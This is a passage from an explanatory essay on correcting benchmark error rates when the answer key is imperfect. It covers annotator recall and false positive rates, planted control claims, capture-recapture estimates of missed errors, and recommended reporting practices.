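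The answer key is also less reliable when errors are rare. Annotators with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 2% would mark 60 of the 100 wrong claims and 198 of the 9,900 correct ones. More than three quarters of the claims marked as errors would actually be correct. A perfect detector would flag only the 100 wrong claims, so it would find just 60 of the 258 marked claims and get a measured recall of 23%.

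### Planting control items

Planted errors can be used to estimate the annotators' recall, but correcting the score also requires their false positive rate, which can be estimated from control claims known to be correct. Testing detectors on the same planted errors gives an estimate of the detectors' recall that doesn't depend on what the annotators noticed.

*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) reports a small test in which researchers put mistakes into a table of information from published work and asked a language model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It missed all 40 cells in which entries had moved to the wrong row or column, and cited page numbers to support the misplaced entries.

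The control items and the benchmark can have different shares of wrong claims, because the formula uses only r and f. But r and f have to be the same in both, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. Control items should therefore be scattered thinly through ordinary texts, not given as a separate test in which half of the claims are wrong.

The correction is too small when planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones. If annotators catch 80% of the planted errors but only 60% of the natural ones, the corrected rate in the first example is 0.058 / 0.78 = 7.4%, instead of 10%.

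Control items also take human effort that could go into labelling the texts directly. Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For all seven, using the human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate than using them to correct the judge. On an easier benchmark, correcting the judge was more precise than using the human labels alone.

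### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate the total number of errors from what two reviewers find, without planting any. Biologists use it to estimate how many animals live in an area. They mark some, release them and count how many of the next catch carry a mark. Researchers introduced the method to software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

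Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors in a text and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If that reviewer catches half of all errors, the 10 errors are half of the total:

N = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The two reviewers found 16 different errors between them, out of an estimated total of about 20, so about four remain. The estimate is rough because the counts are so small. An overlap of 5 would give a total of 24, and an overlap of 7 would give 17.

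The method assumes that reviewers work independently and that all errors are equally hard to find. The estimate can be far too low when some errors are obvious to everyone. In the earlier example with 50 obvious and 50 subtle errors, the annotators and the detector each find 60, with 52 in common, so the estimated total is 60 × 60 / 52, or about 69. Together they have found 68, so only one error seems to be left, but there are 32.

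Sorting the errors by difficulty solves the problem in this example. The estimate is 50 × 50 / 50 = 50 for the obvious errors and 10 × 10 / 2 = 50 for the subtle ones, 100 in all. But the second estimate depends on an overlap of only two errors. If the overlap had been three, it would have been 33.

The bias goes the other way if the reviewers look for different things. If one concentrates on names and the other on numbers, they will find few of the same errors, and the estimate will be too high. False alarms that only one reviewer raises also inflate the estimate, so someone should check the lists for them before calculating it.

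Capture-recapture estimates tend to be too low in software inspections. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to assumptions that real inspections don't fully meet. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. It is therefore safer to treat an estimate from two or three annotators as a rough minimum.

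### What a benchmark should report

The invented benchmark at the start could report its result like this: "Annotators marked 7.8% of claims as wrong. They caught 60 of 100 planted errors and flagged 2 of 100 correct control claims. The corrected error rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 15%." Readers could then judge the correction or redo it with other assumptions.

A benchmark that compares models should give the annotators' or judge's recall (r) and false positive rate (f) for each model. Fiedler recommends reporting r − f for each model, and the difference between them, before trusting any corrected comparison. For single-fact errors, I would also want separate figures for names, numbers, dates and relations, since annotators can have good average recall and still almost never catch one type of error.

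Benchmarks for detectors need some further information:

- Who or what wrote the answer key, what they could look up, and whether they had seen any detector's output. If a detector and the key rely on the same model or the same evidence, the score measures agreement and may say little about how many errors the detector finds.
- Each annotator's marks and the voting rule, so that others can recalculate the scores with a different rule.
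- The detector's recall on planted errors, next to its recall on the errors in the key. A much lower figure on planted errors would suggest shared blind spots, provided that the planted errors aren't simply harder.
- The result of re-checking a random sample of the detector's apparent false alarms. In the example of the very good detector, this would show that all 36 were real errors.
- The share of wrong claims in the test, and the precision to expect when errors are as rare as in ordinary use.
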